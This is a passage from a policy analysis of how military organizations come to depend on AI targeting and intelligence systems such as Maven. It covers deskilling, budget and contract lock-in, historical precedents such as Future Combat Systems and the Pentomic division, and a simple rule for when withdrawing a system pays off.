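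In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients before the AI software was introduced (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent afterward (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study can't show that the software caused the fall. It was observational and compared different patients in the two periods, although the result held after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The centers were also busier in the second period, with 1,382 colonoscopies (734 of them with AI) against 795 in the first, and hurried doctors may miss more. Even with the software's help, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, below their earlier rate without it. Something else, perhaps the workload or the mix of patients, may have lowered both later figures.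 Three months of data also can't show whether the doctors would have recovered or declined further.

The result is still worrying for anyone counting on unaided work as a fallback. In the second period, the doctors still performed nearly half of their examinations without the software, which is far more practice than most organizations would allow for a method they had replaced. If their skill did decline, occasional practice may not be enough to preserve it.

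Schools can also leave an entire generation of staff without a skill. In 1998 the US Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation, which finds a ship's position by measuring the height of the sun and stars above the horizon. Satellite navigation was easier and far more accurate. The academy brought back some instruction in the 2015–16 academic year as a precaution, out of concern that an enemy could disrupt the satellites or the computers that depend on them. By then about seventeen classes had graduated without the course. Most of the officers who had taken it were in senior positions, but junior officers usually take the measurements from the bridge.

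Restoring the course was fairly easy because the skill had survived elsewhere. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching celestial navigation, since its students needed it for their licensing exam. Sextants don't become obsolete, and the government still published the tables of star positions. But a few hours in a classroom don't make a competent navigator, so the skill took longer to regain than the course. If an intelligence headquarters drops its course on reading reports without a model, there may be no other institution still teaching that skill.

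Well-meaning managers can discourage staff from practicing work without AI. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes a US official who refuses to see staff about a piece of work unless they have "run it through AI at least once". The official wanted to make people learn a new skill. Staff can still write the first draft alone under this rule, but they aren't rewarded for it, and within a year the manager may not know who can still do it.

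People who leave take their skills with them, and money doesn't always bring them back quickly. Sweeney cites a 2024 Air Force memo showing a shortage of 1,142 fighter pilots, a gap that had been growing for decades. The Air Force badly wanted those pilots, and an organization will probably try much less hard to keep people whose work a model now does.

### What an auditor can check

Official readiness reports may not contain the information needed to check for dependence. GAO's *Actions Needed to Improve DOD Pilot Training* describes a 2015 Army review that found most drone pilots in certain units had not completed fundamental training tasks. The Army didn't know the full extent of the problem because its units' status reports did not cover it. GAO checked the training records of seven Air Force drone units, which were not a representative sample, and found that an average of 35 percent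 of pilots had completed all their training. Those pilots were training on the system in use, and records of practice at the method it replaced are likely to be worse, if they exist.

Suppose an auditor visits the hypothetical headquarters two years after it adopted its language model, when twenty of the original hundred analysts remain. The table lists what the auditor checks and finds.

| Check | Evidence to request | Finding at the headquarters |
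|---|---|---|
| Unaided practice | Share of staff who did the whole task without the system in the past year | 6 of 20 |
| Former staff | Where they are now and whether they could return | Of 80, 25 have left the service |
| Training | Courses removed or shortened since adoption | Unaided report reading cut from six weeks to one |
| New arrivals | Share who have ever done the job without the system | All 20 current analysts have, but their first replacements have not |
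| Promotion | Appraisal forms and instructions to promotion boards | Appraisals count model proposals checked per day |
| Reserved posts | Jobs open only to people with experience of the system | The chief of targeting must have used the model |
| Fault reports | What happened to the last few people who reported a problem | The analyst who found the discarded reports received a lower appraisal |

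These findings change the earlier estimate of what the headquarters could do without its model. Twenty analysts could read 400 reports a day if all of them worked at the old speed. If only the six who have practiced can do so, the immediate capacity is closer to 120, or about 1 percent of the reports coming in. Recalling everyone still in the service would bring the staff to 75, enough for 1,500 reports a day, which is still fewer than the 2,000 the headquarters handled before the model arrived. To get back to 2,000, the commander would have to rebuild the training course and then train 25 new analysts.

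Even the six may not read reports as well as they used to, as the Polish result suggests. The auditor could turn the model off, give them old reports whose significance is now known, and compare their results with the headquarters' results from before adoption. Without a record from that time, nobody can tell whether performance has declined, so the easiest time to prepare for this check is before the system arrives. The "whole task" also needs a strict definition, because an analyst who rejects one of the model's proposals has exercised judgment but has not found a target in a pile of unsorted reports.

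Auditors should look first at changes to courses and appraisal forms, because these happen early and are easy to reverse. By the time a quarter of the former staff have left the service, an auditor is mostly recording expertise that is already lost. A single finding can also mislead. For example, requiring the chief of targeting to know the model is sensible while the headquarters uses it, and becomes a problem only if nobody who knows the older method can get the job.

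Fault reporting is the hardest item to judge from documents, since almost every organization has a policy that encourages it. The auditor should instead trace actual fault reports and see what happened to the people who made them. At the headquarters, the analyst spent three weeks proving that the model was discarding contradictory reports, checked fewer proposals during that time, and got a worse appraisal as a result. The other nineteen analysts will have noticed that reporting a fault hurt their colleague's appraisal. The commander could remove this penalty just by changing the appraisal form to count a confirmed fault as work done.

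## Checking dependence in budgets and contracts

Budgets and contracts can keep a system in place after its users have come to doubt it. The commander of the hypothetical headquarters can rewrite an appraisal form in an afternoon, but bringing back eighty analysts takes money. If the headquarters gave up the funding for their pay when it adopted the model, the commander has to request it again.

### From a trial to a permanent budget line

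A pilot usually runs on money that an office can spare for about a year, and it ends unless someone finds more. According to DefenseScoop, a system that becomes a program of record enters the Future Years Defense Program, the Pentagon's five-year plan for money and forces. Congress still approves the money each year, so the plan doesn't guarantee funding for later years. But once a program is in the plan, it stays in by default, and its opponents have to argue for a change.

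Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that Maven's designation as a program of record is mainly a signal to the services to start organizing training and maintenance. She also thought that Maven had grown so quickly because it had little structure, and that it would have grown more slowly as a program of record. If so, much of the military's dependence on Maven developed before the permanent funding, and an auditor who waits for a program to become official will find much of the dependence already in place.

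The Pentagon planned to spend $103 million in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in fiscal 2026 on Mission Command Applications, the budget line that pays for Maven. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, it asked for more than $2 billion, roughly twenty times the 2025 figure. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) adds that more than $1.5 billion of the request would expand access to Maven, and that the Pentagon plans to ask for over $1.9 billion in each of the following four years. Officials attributed the 2027 increase to Maven's change from a "rapidly deployed product" to a program of record. The March 2026 memo had set a deadline of the end of September for that change.

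Besides licenses, the money pays for cloud computing, for engineers who connect new data sources and turn staff procedures into software, and for other companies to build applications on top of Maven. Those companies will have a reason to defend Maven even though they don't own it.

### Spending the savings early

Suppose each of the eighty analysts costs the headquarters $150,000 a year, or $12 million in total. When the model arrives, budget officers cut $12 million from each year of the five-year plan and give the $60 million to something else, although the saving is still only a forecast. Kuo's desperate services did the same when they paid for a new capability by cutting older ones. An organization under no strain can do it too, because promising a saving is the easiest way to get a new system approved.

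If the fault is discovered in November 2026, the commander has missed the 2027 budget, and new money for analysts would normally arrive in October 2027. The Pentagon can move some funds sooner, but it has to take them from another program. Dropping the model would free the money spent on its fees, but Congress usually funds military pay separately from software and limits transfers between the two. The budget calendar alone could add most of a year to the exit time.

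Outsiders can't easily check the savings from Maven. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in Army evaluations in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. It adds that the Pentagon has no independent way to measure whether the gap has closed. The 60 percent figure is probably out of date, because AI has improved so much since 2024. Still, a budget will overstate the savings if it includes the reduction in analysts but leaves out any extra errors Maven makes.

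### Sunk cost and switching cost

Money already spent on a system is a sunk cost. The organization can't recover it, so it should not affect the decision whether to keep the system. Switching costs, such as recruitment, retraining and termination fees, are what the organization would still have to pay to change over. They are part of the exit cost and should count in the decision.

Suppose the headquarters has already spent $40 million on its model, and its superiors would accept the old volume of reports. Over the next five years, keeping the model would cost $80 million ($50 million in fees and $30 million to find and repair the damage from its fault). Going back to analysts would cost $72 million ($60 million in pay and $12 million for recruitment and retraining), so the headquarters should withdraw the model. An officer who adds the $40 million to the cost of leaving, believing that withdrawal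 would waste it, gets $112 million and wrongly keeps the model.

Now suppose so many former analysts have left the service that recruitment and retraining would cost $25 million. Withdrawing the faulty model would then cost $85 million, which is $5 million more than keeping it. Redoing the arithmetic can correct the officer's mistake, but it won't lower a switching cost that has really risen. When someone tells an auditor that the organization has "invested too much to stop", the auditor should find out whether that person is making the officer's mistake or describing a real switching cost.

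### Future Combat Systems

The US Army once tied almost its entire modernization to one program, Future Combat Systems, and then had to give it up. It was the largest and most ambitious acquisition program the Army had ever planned, according to *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), a history the Army commissioned from the research organization RAND. The Army planned to design a whole brigade from scratch, with crewed vehicles, drones, ground robots and sensors on one wireless network, while developing new doctrine for it. When development began in 2003, the Army expected to spend 10 years developing the equipment and 13 years buying it. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2010) gives the goal as 15 brigades, about a third of the active force.

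The crewed vehicles had to weigh less than 20 tons, compared with more than 60 for an Abrams tank, so that a C-130 transport plane could carry them. Better information was supposed to make up for the thinner armor by letting crews find the enemy first and act first. RAND found that the two most important capabilities, transport by C-130 and real-time intelligence, had the weakest technical support. The Army had held war games in the late 1990s to identify problems with such ideas, but came to treat the games as proof that the ideas worked.

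Between 2003 and 2009 the estimated cost rose from $89.8 billion to $159.3 billion in constant dollars. The date for the first usable units slipped by more than four and a half years, and the planned software more than tripled, to 114 million lines of code. In 2007 the Army cut the number of systems from 18 to 14, but by RAND's figures the estimated cost fell by only about 6 percent, partly because the Army wanted more units of some remaining systems.

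From the start, GAO considered the Army's Future Combat Systems program too immature to meet the Pentagon's own standards. According to IEEE Spectrum's *US Army's Future Combat Systems Program Formally Terminated*, General Peter Schoomaker, a former Army chief of staff, admitted after the Army signed the 2003 contract that the program had only a 28 percent chance of success. But according to RAND, officials found it hard to back away from the planned capabilities because they had promised Congress and the public so much so early, and the involvement of the Army's most senior leaders made the requirements harder to relax.

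Legislators had also acquired a stake in parts of the program. Congress told the Army to field one of the vehicles, a cannon, by fiscal 2010. But Congress also made the program easier to examine. The Army had begun with a single budget line, which let managers move money freely among the systems, and by 2008 congressional interest had increased the number to eight. Some participants thought this defeated the program's purpose.

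Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced in April 2009 that he would cancel the vehicles and restructure the rest, shortly before a review that Congress had ordered. He gave four reasons:

- The vehicle design still raised significant unanswered questions.
- Vehicles that relied on information in place of armor did not reflect the lessons of Iraq and Afghanistan.
- The program had no role for the heavily armored MRAP trucks on which the Pentagon had recently spent $25 billion.
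- The contract had a very unattractive fee structure.

The Pentagon formally canceled the whole program on June 23. RAND puts the spending by then at about $14 billion and GAO at about $18 billion. *The Case for Caution* (Plummer, 2025) says "tens of billions of dollars", which is more than either estimate supports.

Even by GAO's figure, nearly nine-tenths of the projected cost had not yet been spent. Gates could treat the $18 billion as sunk and ask whether the program was worth roughly $140 billion more. This made cancellation much easier to defend than it would have been after the Army had bought the vehicles.

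The cancellation left the Army without a new combat vehicle. GAO reported that the first replacements would not arrive before late fiscal 2017, so the Army planned to upgrade its older tanks and other vehicles and put MRAPs into 20 brigades. An Army task force rejected the central assumption that information could substitute for heavy armor. Plummer writes that the program's end also left a "conceptual vacuum" that some people think the Army is still trying to fill.

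Parts of the program continued after it ended. In December 2009 the Pentagon approved initial production of some of the program's radios, sensors and robots for one brigade. Officials acknowledged that the equipment was immature and unreliable, but they wanted to get new equipment to troops quickly. By the time RAND published its history of the program, only a few of these items were still in development.

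Future Combat Systems is good evidence that a very large program can end, even one backed by a service's top leaders. It is also evidence that the end comes late, since it took six years, a civilian secretary and two wars that exposed the weakness of light armor. The Army still had an advantage that users of an AI system may lack. No brigade had yet exchanged its old vehicles for the new ones, so when Gates ended the program, soldiers kept using equipment they already knew.

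### The Army's agreement with Palantir

On July 31, 2025, the U.S. Army (2025) announced an agreement that merged 75 contracts for Palantir's software, 15 of them held by Palantir, into one. It runs for up to ten years and has a ceiling of $10 billion, which the Army is not obliged to spend. Programs choose from a single catalog with unit prices and buy only what they fund, according to Defense-Aerospace's *U.S. Army Consolidates Software Buying Under $10B Deal With Palantir* (2025). Larger purchases get larger discounts, and other defense agencies may use the agreement too.

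The Army had sensible reasons for its deal with Palantir. Its contracting chief told reporters that separate contracts with one company risked buying the same thing twice at different prices (Nextgov, *The Army’s giant data deal with Palantir is a harbinger*, 2025). Its chief information officer said the deal would be "one of many" such agreements.

The deputy defense secretary's March 2026 memo also moved all Maven contracts to the Army's agreement, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). The original Maven contract, signed in 2024, was worth up to $480 million over five years. A year later, the Pentagon raised that ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. If Maven keeps its 2027 share of the Mission Command Applications line, the Pentagon will spend roughly $7 billion on Maven by 2031. Some of that will go to other companies,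 but spending at that rate would still have soon reached the old contract's ceiling.

Officials have described the ownership of the Maven Smart System in different ways. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an October message in which Marine Corps officials describe Maven as government-owned commercial software that a contractor operates, with data and interfaces that belong to the Defense Department. But the Pentagon's AI chief has called it "Palantir's software-as-a-service product", and customers who buy software as a service normally pay for access and don't own the code. Kane and Chaudhry write that vendor contracts often fail to secure the Pentagon's right to train AI on data from its own operations.

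It is also unclear from the Marine Corps description who holds the prompts that staff have written for the language models, or the workflows (sequences of steps) they have built in Maven. Both matter most for substitution, since another company's system would need them. Even if the Pentagon owns a workflow, it may not run on another company's software. For a withdrawal, analysts mainly need the underlying reports and a record of past decisions that they can read without Maven.

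### Are subscriptions easier to end?

Software should be easier to leave than a ship or an aircraft. A navy that cancels a half-built ship has already paid for steel it can't use, and the shipyard's workers can appeal to their representative in Congress, whereas a software license can be left to lapse. The Army's agreement with Palantir fits this view, since the Army could cut its orders sharply without breaking any promise to spend. Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025) reports that four months before signing the agreement, the Army had dropped plans for a different $10 billion software contract.

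The objection is right about the supplier's bill, though the Army might lose some of its discounts if it orders less, but it is weaker about the work that depends on the system. An air force that stops buying an aircraft can gradually retire the ones it owns as it trains people on something else, whereas everyone may lose a subscription tool on the same day. So an organization may need to keep paying for a system it distrusts until its fallback is ready.

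Subscriptions also lead to purchases that don't lapse. Harper reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon technology official, said in September 2026 that one of the department's main legislative goals was money for "AI Arsenal", a program of government-owned data centers for classified work. Those centers could presumably run any company's models, so they would make the Pentagon less dependent on particular suppliers but give it another reason to keep using AI.

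### Budget and contract checks

An auditor can learn most of what matters from the contract, the five-year plan and one practical test.

- Termination terms: Check how much notice the organization must give, what it would pay to leave, and whether the supplier must keep the service running during the exit time. Kane and Chaudhry report that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires the Pentagon to end contracts with companies that limit its use of their technology. The auditor should look for an equally clear right to leave because the system is faulty.
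- Data rights: Ask staff to export a month of reports, model proposals, prompts and workflows, and then open them without the supplier's software. A successful export is better evidence than a clause in the contract.
- Savings already booked: Compare the staff budget from before adoption with the current five-year plan. For each cut, ask for the test that justified it, and compare the dates. If the cut came first, the organization has spent a saving it had not yet proved.
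- Money for the fallback: Find the budget line that pays for unaided practice, the old courses and any older equipment. If that money sits inside the AI system's own line, its manager can spend it on the system whenever funds run short, much as the managers of Future Combat Systems could at first move money among its parts.

The hypothetical headquarters easily passes the first check because it can end its contract on 30 days' notice without a fee. But its plan through 2031 no longer includes the $12 million a year for analysts, and it has no money set aside for practice without the model. A commander who gave notice in December 2026 would lose the model in January and would normally have no new money for analysts until October.

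## Checking dependence in doctrine, unit design and pace of work

Even if Congress paid for eighty more analysts tomorrow, the hypothetical headquarters might still be unable to do what war plans require of it. Armed services build a technology into their plans in stages. Officers write doctrine that assumes the technology works. Others use the doctrine to decide how many people and weapons each kind of unit needs, and planners then assign tasks that such a unit should be able to perform. The resulting plan may not mention the technology. It might require 500 proposed targets on the first day of a war, and the planner who wrote that number may not know that meeting it depends on a language model.

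### An army designed for nuclear war

In the late 1950s the US Army redesigned its infantry for nuclear war, and by 1964 it had undone the change. Since the Second World War, each infantry division had fought with three regiments. In October 1956 General Maxwell Taylor, the Army's chief of staff, announced that five "battle groups" would replace them in a new formation called the Pentomic division, from *penta* (five) and *atomic*.

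Taylor expected the battle groups to spread out so widely that none would be worth attacking with a nuclear weapon. They would gather quickly to exploit the Army's own nuclear strikes and then scatter again. A RAND history, *The U.S. Army Division in the Twentieth Century*, describes a battle group of 1,427 soldiers as large enough to fight on its own but small enough to be expendable. The redesign also cut an infantry division from 18,804 soldiers to 13,748.

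The Army was short of money and purpose because President Eisenhower relied on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation, which favored the Air Force. The Army's budget fell from $16 billion in 1953 to $9.3 billion in 1961. Kuo's *Military Magic* uses the division to test his theory about overstretched services.

The design assumed long-range radios, enough armored carriers to move scattered troops, and nuclear firepower to make up for a smaller force. Byler (2020), in *The Pentomic Transition*, notes that the doctrine depended on technology the Army had imagined but not yet developed. Taylor nevertheless ordered every infantry and airborne division to convert by the middle of 1958. Earlier tests had revealed little. In 1955 exercises, commanders could use only scripted nuclear strikes, so nobody learned how such strikes would affect troop movements.

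In February 1958 the Army tested the new division in Germany, in a maneuver with more than 125,000 soldiers, and found that it lacked technology its design relied on. Officers reported afterward that the radios were heavy, unreliable and too weak to reach scattered companies. A division had enough armored carriers to move only one of its five battle groups at a time. The battle group's own mortars had a range of about 4,000 meters, too short to cover units as spread out as the doctrine required. Without nuclear support, the infantry would have had too few guns for an ordinary battle.

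The Pentomic division never fought a war. General Paul Freeman later said, "Thank God we never had to go to war with it." A battle group sent to Lebanon in 1958 helped secure Beirut's airport and port but left the Lebanese army to deal with the rebels.

### How the Army went back

In December 1960 the Army's vice chief of staff asked for a new design, and in about three months planners produced ROAD (Reorganization Objective Army Divisions). It again gave the division three main fighting headquarters, now brigades, and let commanders move battalions among them as the task required. President Kennedy announced his approval in May 1961.

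In *Memorandum from McNamara to President Kennedy, January 21* (1962), Defense Secretary Robert McNamara listed three faults the Army had found in the Pentomic division. Its organization was too rigid, it depended too much on outside units for support, and its commanders had too many units to control, sometimes as many as twelve. He wrote that the new division had evolved from the one that fought in the Second World War and Korea, rather than from the Pentomic division.

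The Army wanted to convert every division by mid-1963. McNamara refused, because so much reorganization at once would have left too few divisions ready to fight. He also wanted a year of field tests and recommended forming two new divisions on the ROAD pattern first. The Army tested two divisions in 1962 and converted the rest between January 1963 and May 1964. The exit time was three years, counted from Kennedy's announcement.

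The Army could reverse the Pentomic reorganization partly because some of the Army had never changed. Its armored divisions had kept their "combat commands", headquarters that led whatever mix of battalions a mission needed. The RAND history calls the combat command the parent of the modern brigade, so armored officers had been practicing much of the ROAD system throughout the Pentomic years. The infantry's ordinary weapons had also changed little, because in fiscal 1957 the Army spent 43 percent of its research budget on missiles and nuclear weapons and less than 5 percent on vehicles. This neglect happened to make the return easier, because soldiers already knew most of the equipment. Many officers who had led battalions in Korea were presumably still serving too.

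A change of national strategy also helped the Army abandon the Pentomic division. Kennedy wanted forces that could fight without nuclear weapons, and the Army's authorized strength rose by 31,000 between 1961 and 1963. In *A Tale of Two Armies*, Curran (2022) argues that Army leaders had never accepted Eisenhower's strategy, and that shortages of money and people had distorted the division they meant to build. They quickly dropped the division once the strategy changed. Taylor, who had retired by then, thought the Army should reinforce it instead of replacing it. If he had still been chief of staff, the decision might have taken longer.

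The Army was also lucky that neither the Berlin crisis of 1961 nor the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led to war. Both came after Kennedy had approved the new design but before most divisions had converted, so in a war much of the infantry would have fought in an organization that the Army had already decided to scrap.

The extra soldiers and equipment were manageable. Each division needed about 1,500 more soldiers. The Army estimated that the new design would raise its equipment shortfall from $8 billion to $9.5 billion, but McNamara thought most of the increase was not essential to the reorganization. For example, the Army was short of 7,600 new M60 tanks, but it still had 10,000 serviceable older ones. The bigger problem was several years of reduced readiness. Plummer writes that the Pentomic experiment took nearly a decade, while Curran counts about five years of actual use. Seven and a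 half years passed between Taylor's announcement and the last conversion.

Like the British with their tanks, the Army changed how it organized around nuclear weapons but kept the weapons. A ROAD division still had a battalion of nuclear rockets. Giving up nuclear weapons altogether would have been much harder, because the Army would have needed another way to counter the larger Soviet forces in Europe.

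The carriers that the Pentomic design needed arrived too late. In August 1961, three months after Kennedy approved the division that replaced it, McNamara sent almost 1,500 modern carriers to the Army in Germany. A headquarters that cuts its staff because it expects to use next year's model takes a similar risk, since the model could be as good as the supplier promised and still arrive late.

### The pace of Operation Epic Fury

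An organization can also come to depend on a system's speed without changing its official structure. In Operation Epic Fury, the American air war against Iran in 2026, the military used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

Estimates of how much slower the military would have been without AI depend on the baseline. The official cited by Steckler put the pace before image-recognition software at under 100 targets a day. At that rate, staff would have needed more than ten days for the first day's targets and more than 130 days for 13,000. But Kane and Chaudhry write that the opening tempo was more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, so the military had once managed somewhat less than half the speed without any language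 model.

The two baselines may count different things, and the 2003 force probably had far more people working on targets. Targets also differ from strikes, and staff can prepare many targets before a war begins. Anyone who says that a campaign would be "ten times slower" without AI should therefore say which older force they are comparing it with.

The same official's figures suggest that the military depended more on image recognition than on Claude, since staff had reached 1,000 targets a day before they had Claude. If that number is right, the military could have kept up the campaign's average pace without a language model, and perhaps the pace of the first day too. A future plan that requires 5,000 targets a day, the reported pace with Claude, would need both image recognition and a language model. An auditor should separately estimate the loss from withdrawing each part of a system,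 since a commander may want to withdraw only one.

### Twenty people or two thousand

The claim that 20 people with Maven can do the work of 2,000 comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop the software. The corps, which deploys at short notice, improved Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practiced finding, checking and assigning targets, first in simulations and eventually with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed people involved and observed one of the development exercises.

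The 2,000 people served the American cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war, a cell many people consider the most efficient in US military history. The comparison is between an exercise and a war, and the 2,000 may include supporting staff whose equivalents Probasco leaves out of the 20.

At least 21 companies were also supplying software or services for Maven, and their developers revised it in 90-day cycles. Probasco's comparison does not include how many targets either group handled or how many it got right.

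Even so, the effect of giving up AI is easy to calculate. If one person with AI does the work of *r* people without it, a unit that gives up AI needs *r* times its present staff to keep its pace. With the same staff, its pace falls to 1/*r* of what it was. The table applies this to a cell of 20.

| Work of one person with AI (*r*) | Staff needed to keep the pace unaided | Pace with the same 20 people | Pace if 80 more join |
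|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 100 | 20% | 100% |
| 10 people | 200 | 10% | 50% |
| 25 people | 500 | 4% | 20% |
| 100 people | 2,000 | 1% | 5% |

The hypothetical headquarters is in the third row because its twenty analysts process 10,000 reports a day with the model and 400 without it. The 18th Airborne's reported ratio is in the fourth row. Even if that ratio were ten times too high, the cell would still need 180 more people or have to work at a tenth of its pace.

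The table is also optimistic because it assumes that everyone can still do the work at the old speed, and that 2,000 people can divide it as easily as 20. New staff would need secure computers, supervisors and security clearances, and Kane and Chaudhry report that a clearance for an engineer takes most of a year. In practice a commander would probably bring back some people and accept a slower pace. The commander would then have to choose which work to drop, which is difficult if the model previously did the sorting.

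A fast pace can make corrections impractical even when they stop short of withdrawing the system. Army leaders hope that Maven will let a unit make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared the work equally, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. That is enough to dismiss some obvious mistakes, but American doctrine requires staff to identify a target positively, estimate the likely harm to civilians and obtain legal review before a commander approves a strike. If these steps took one person ten minutes, the same 20 people could make only 120 decisions an hour. A commander who distrusted the model and ordered these more careful checks would reduce the pace by 88 percent.

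### Whether to reorganize around AI

Plummer, a former defense official, treats the Pentomic division as a warning. Plummer argues that the Pentagon should not reorganize its forces around AI until it has extraordinary confidence that AI will transform war and work reliably in combat. Until then, the Pentagon should use AI where the technology has proved useful, such as in intelligence analysis, logistics, training and administration. Plummer also wants the Pentagon to replace its outdated computer systems and let units experiment, so that they find failures before it commits to a purchase. Independent testers should try to break any AI system before the military uses it to choose and strike targets, in Plummer's view.

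Some of Plummer's evidence is dated, such as the example of marines who got past an autonomous weapon's sensors by hiding in a cardboard box. The article appeared in December 2025, before Epic Fury, and AI models have improved a great deal since then. The historical argument holds up better, because a technology can improve quickly and still arrive too late for the units designed around it.

Others think this caution wastes most of AI's value. Silver, Sick and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare and Organizational Design*, argue that organizations benefit from AI only if they also change their people, structure, processes and incentives. They cite an estimate that only a quarter of the companies experimenting with AI had gained real value from it. They write that even large companies often use AI to speed up existing work instead of redesigning it. They want the military to let lower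 levels make more decisions and to form teams that combine specialties. The Pentagon's AI strategy, which Steckler quotes, similarly calls for "re-imagining" how the military operates.

The 18th Airborne's experience partly supports Silver and colleagues. The corps changed its procedures and the software together, and it would probably have gained much less if it had given Maven to a staff that kept its old procedures. However, Silver and colleagues also cite a study in which trained users worked 25 percent faster with AI, apparently without any redesign of their organization. The article explicitly leaves out the vulnerabilities that AI tools might create, so its case for redesign omits one of the main risks, which is that a redesigned unit has more to lose if the tool fails.

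Plummer's advice to delay formal redesign will not prevent dependence unless someone also watches staffing and pace of work. The list of safe uses includes intelligence analysis, but a unit doing that work can come to rely on 20 people for what once took hundreds or thousands. The hypothetical headquarters came to depend on the model as heavily as if someone had designed it that way, even though nobody there proposed a reorganization.

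McNamara's handling of the ROAD division suggests a way to get some of the benefits of redesign with less risk. The Army tested the new organization on newly formed divisions, which had no readiness to lose, while most of the others kept their existing structure. A service could likewise redesign a few headquarters completely around AI and leave the rest alone until it has good evidence. This would be slower and more expensive, and headquarters that work differently are harder to combine in a war. It would protect the older method only if the remaining headquarters kept enough people to use it.

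### Doctrine checks

War plans are the best place to start, because they may contain requirements that staff can meet only with the system, even if nobody has recorded that dependence. An auditor should list every time-based requirement, such as the number of targets per day or the hours allowed to answer a request, and ask the staff to recalculate each one for work without the system. Suppose the hypothetical headquarters must read every report within a day. Without the model, its twenty analysts would fall another 9,600 reports behind each day and have more than 67,000 unread after a week. The auditor should also ask when each requirement last rose, and whether anyone checked at the time that people could meet it without the system.

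The official list of a unit's posts will show whether the commander could bring people back. If a post has been abolished rather than left vacant, someone senior must create it again before anyone can fill it. The Pentomic infantry division had no battalion headquarters (Terpeluk, 1995, *Lessons from the Past and a Vision of the Future*), so infantry officers lost the job in which they would normally have learned to command several companies. Abolished posts also have no one in them to argue for their return, and this would apply to the eighty analysts' posts. By contrast, brigades still existed in 1920, when an Army committee wanted to keep them in the division partly because removing them would have eliminated jobs for brigadier generals.

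Written procedures for doing the work by hand may have disappeared too, or may describe offices and forms that no longer exist. The auditor can give the old manual and a day's reports to an officer who joined after the model was introduced, and see how much of the work the officer can do. Rewriting procedures takes time even when the organization knows what it wants. The Army finished the outline of the ROAD division in about three months, but then had to work out detailed lists of people and equipment and write new field manuals.

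Allies can also make withdrawal harder. When the Army adopted the ROAD division, its organization became more like those of its main NATO allies, which McNamara counted as an advantage. Leaving Maven could have the opposite effect, since CSIS reports that NATO allies use it too. An ally with the same system may also be unable to help if a fault affects both countries. The auditor should find out which allied plans rely on the headquarters' work and whether any ally could still do that work by hand. Suppose two allied commands have stopped reading reports themselves because the headquarters sends them its proposals every morning. If the commander withdrew the model, those commands would lose most of their targets too, and their governments would probably object.

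## Estimating when withdrawal stops being practical

After checking careers, budgets and doctrine, an auditor still has to tell the commander whether the headquarters could stop using its model. That depends on how long withdrawal would take, what it would cost, how much harm a fault in the model does, and how sure anyone can be that the fault is real. Even rough estimates of these can show when withdrawal is no longer worth ordering.

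### Exit time

A withdrawal involves several chains of work that can run in parallel, but the steps within each chain must be done in order, so the exit time is the time the longest chain takes. The table gives invented figures for the hypothetical headquarters, assuming its superiors would accept a return to the old 2,000 reports a day.

| Chain | Steps | Three months after adoption | Two years after adoption |
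|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Write, test and approve a manual procedure | None needed, since the old procedure is still in force | 3 months |
| Workflows | Move data out of the model's software and rearrange the planners' day | 2 months | 5 months |
| People | Find money, bring in analysts and train them | 1 month | 12 months |
| **Exit time** | | **2 months** | **12 months** |

After two years, the commander has to wait about ten months for new money, then spend two more months rebuilding and teaching the training course. This assumes that the 25 new analysts already hold security clearances. If they could apply only once the money arrived, and the clearances took six months, the exit time would rise from about 12 months to about 18.

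Faster approvals would not shorten the exit, because the analysts would still not be ready until month twelve. A reserve fund that let the commander hire cleared analysts at once would cut the people chain to about two months. The exit would then take five months, the time needed to rebuild the workflows. If the headquarters were replacing its model with another, the approval chain would include a security review of the new model and might well be the longest.

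Such an estimate can easily leave out a step. The Pentagon planned to remove Claude by the end of August 2026 but didn't stop using it until early October because it was built into several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news report that cites the BBC.

### Exit cost

Exit cost includes both money and lost performance, so the estimate needs a common unit. Suppose the commander's superiors measure losses in points, where one point is a loss they would pay $1 million to avoid. Three months after adoption, the loss from withdrawing would be 40 points, mostly from disruption, because reports still arrive at close to the old rate. After two years it would be 100 points, with about 30 for recruitment, training and extra pay, and the other 70 for the reports that a hundred analysts would leave unread. The estimate excludes the money already spent on the model,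 which is a sunk cost.

The 70 points are the hardest part to estimate because someone has to judge what the unread reports are worth. Counting them would exaggerate the loss if most contain nothing useful.

### A rule for when withdrawal pays

The following rule is a simplified illustration and not an official method. It uses five quantities:

- *C* is the exit cost.
- *h* is the monthly harm if the safety finding is right.
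- *D* is the number of months the organization would otherwise go on using the system.
- *T* is the exit time in months.
- *p* is the decision-maker's confidence that the finding is right, from 0 to 1.

Suppose the model keeps running until the fallback is ready. Withdrawal then prevents harm only in the remaining *D* − *T* months. If the finding is right, that saves *h* × (*D* − *T*). If it is wrong, withdrawal saves nothing, but the organization pays *C* either way. Withdrawal therefore pays on average when *p* × *h* × (*D* − *T*) is greater than *C*, or:

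*p* > *C* / (*h* × (*D* − *T*))

Suppose the fault at the headquarters does 10 points of harm a month, nearly all of it through missed threats and badly chosen targets, and that the headquarters would use the model for another 24 months if it were not withdrawn.

| Situation | *C* | *T* | Months of harm prevented | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
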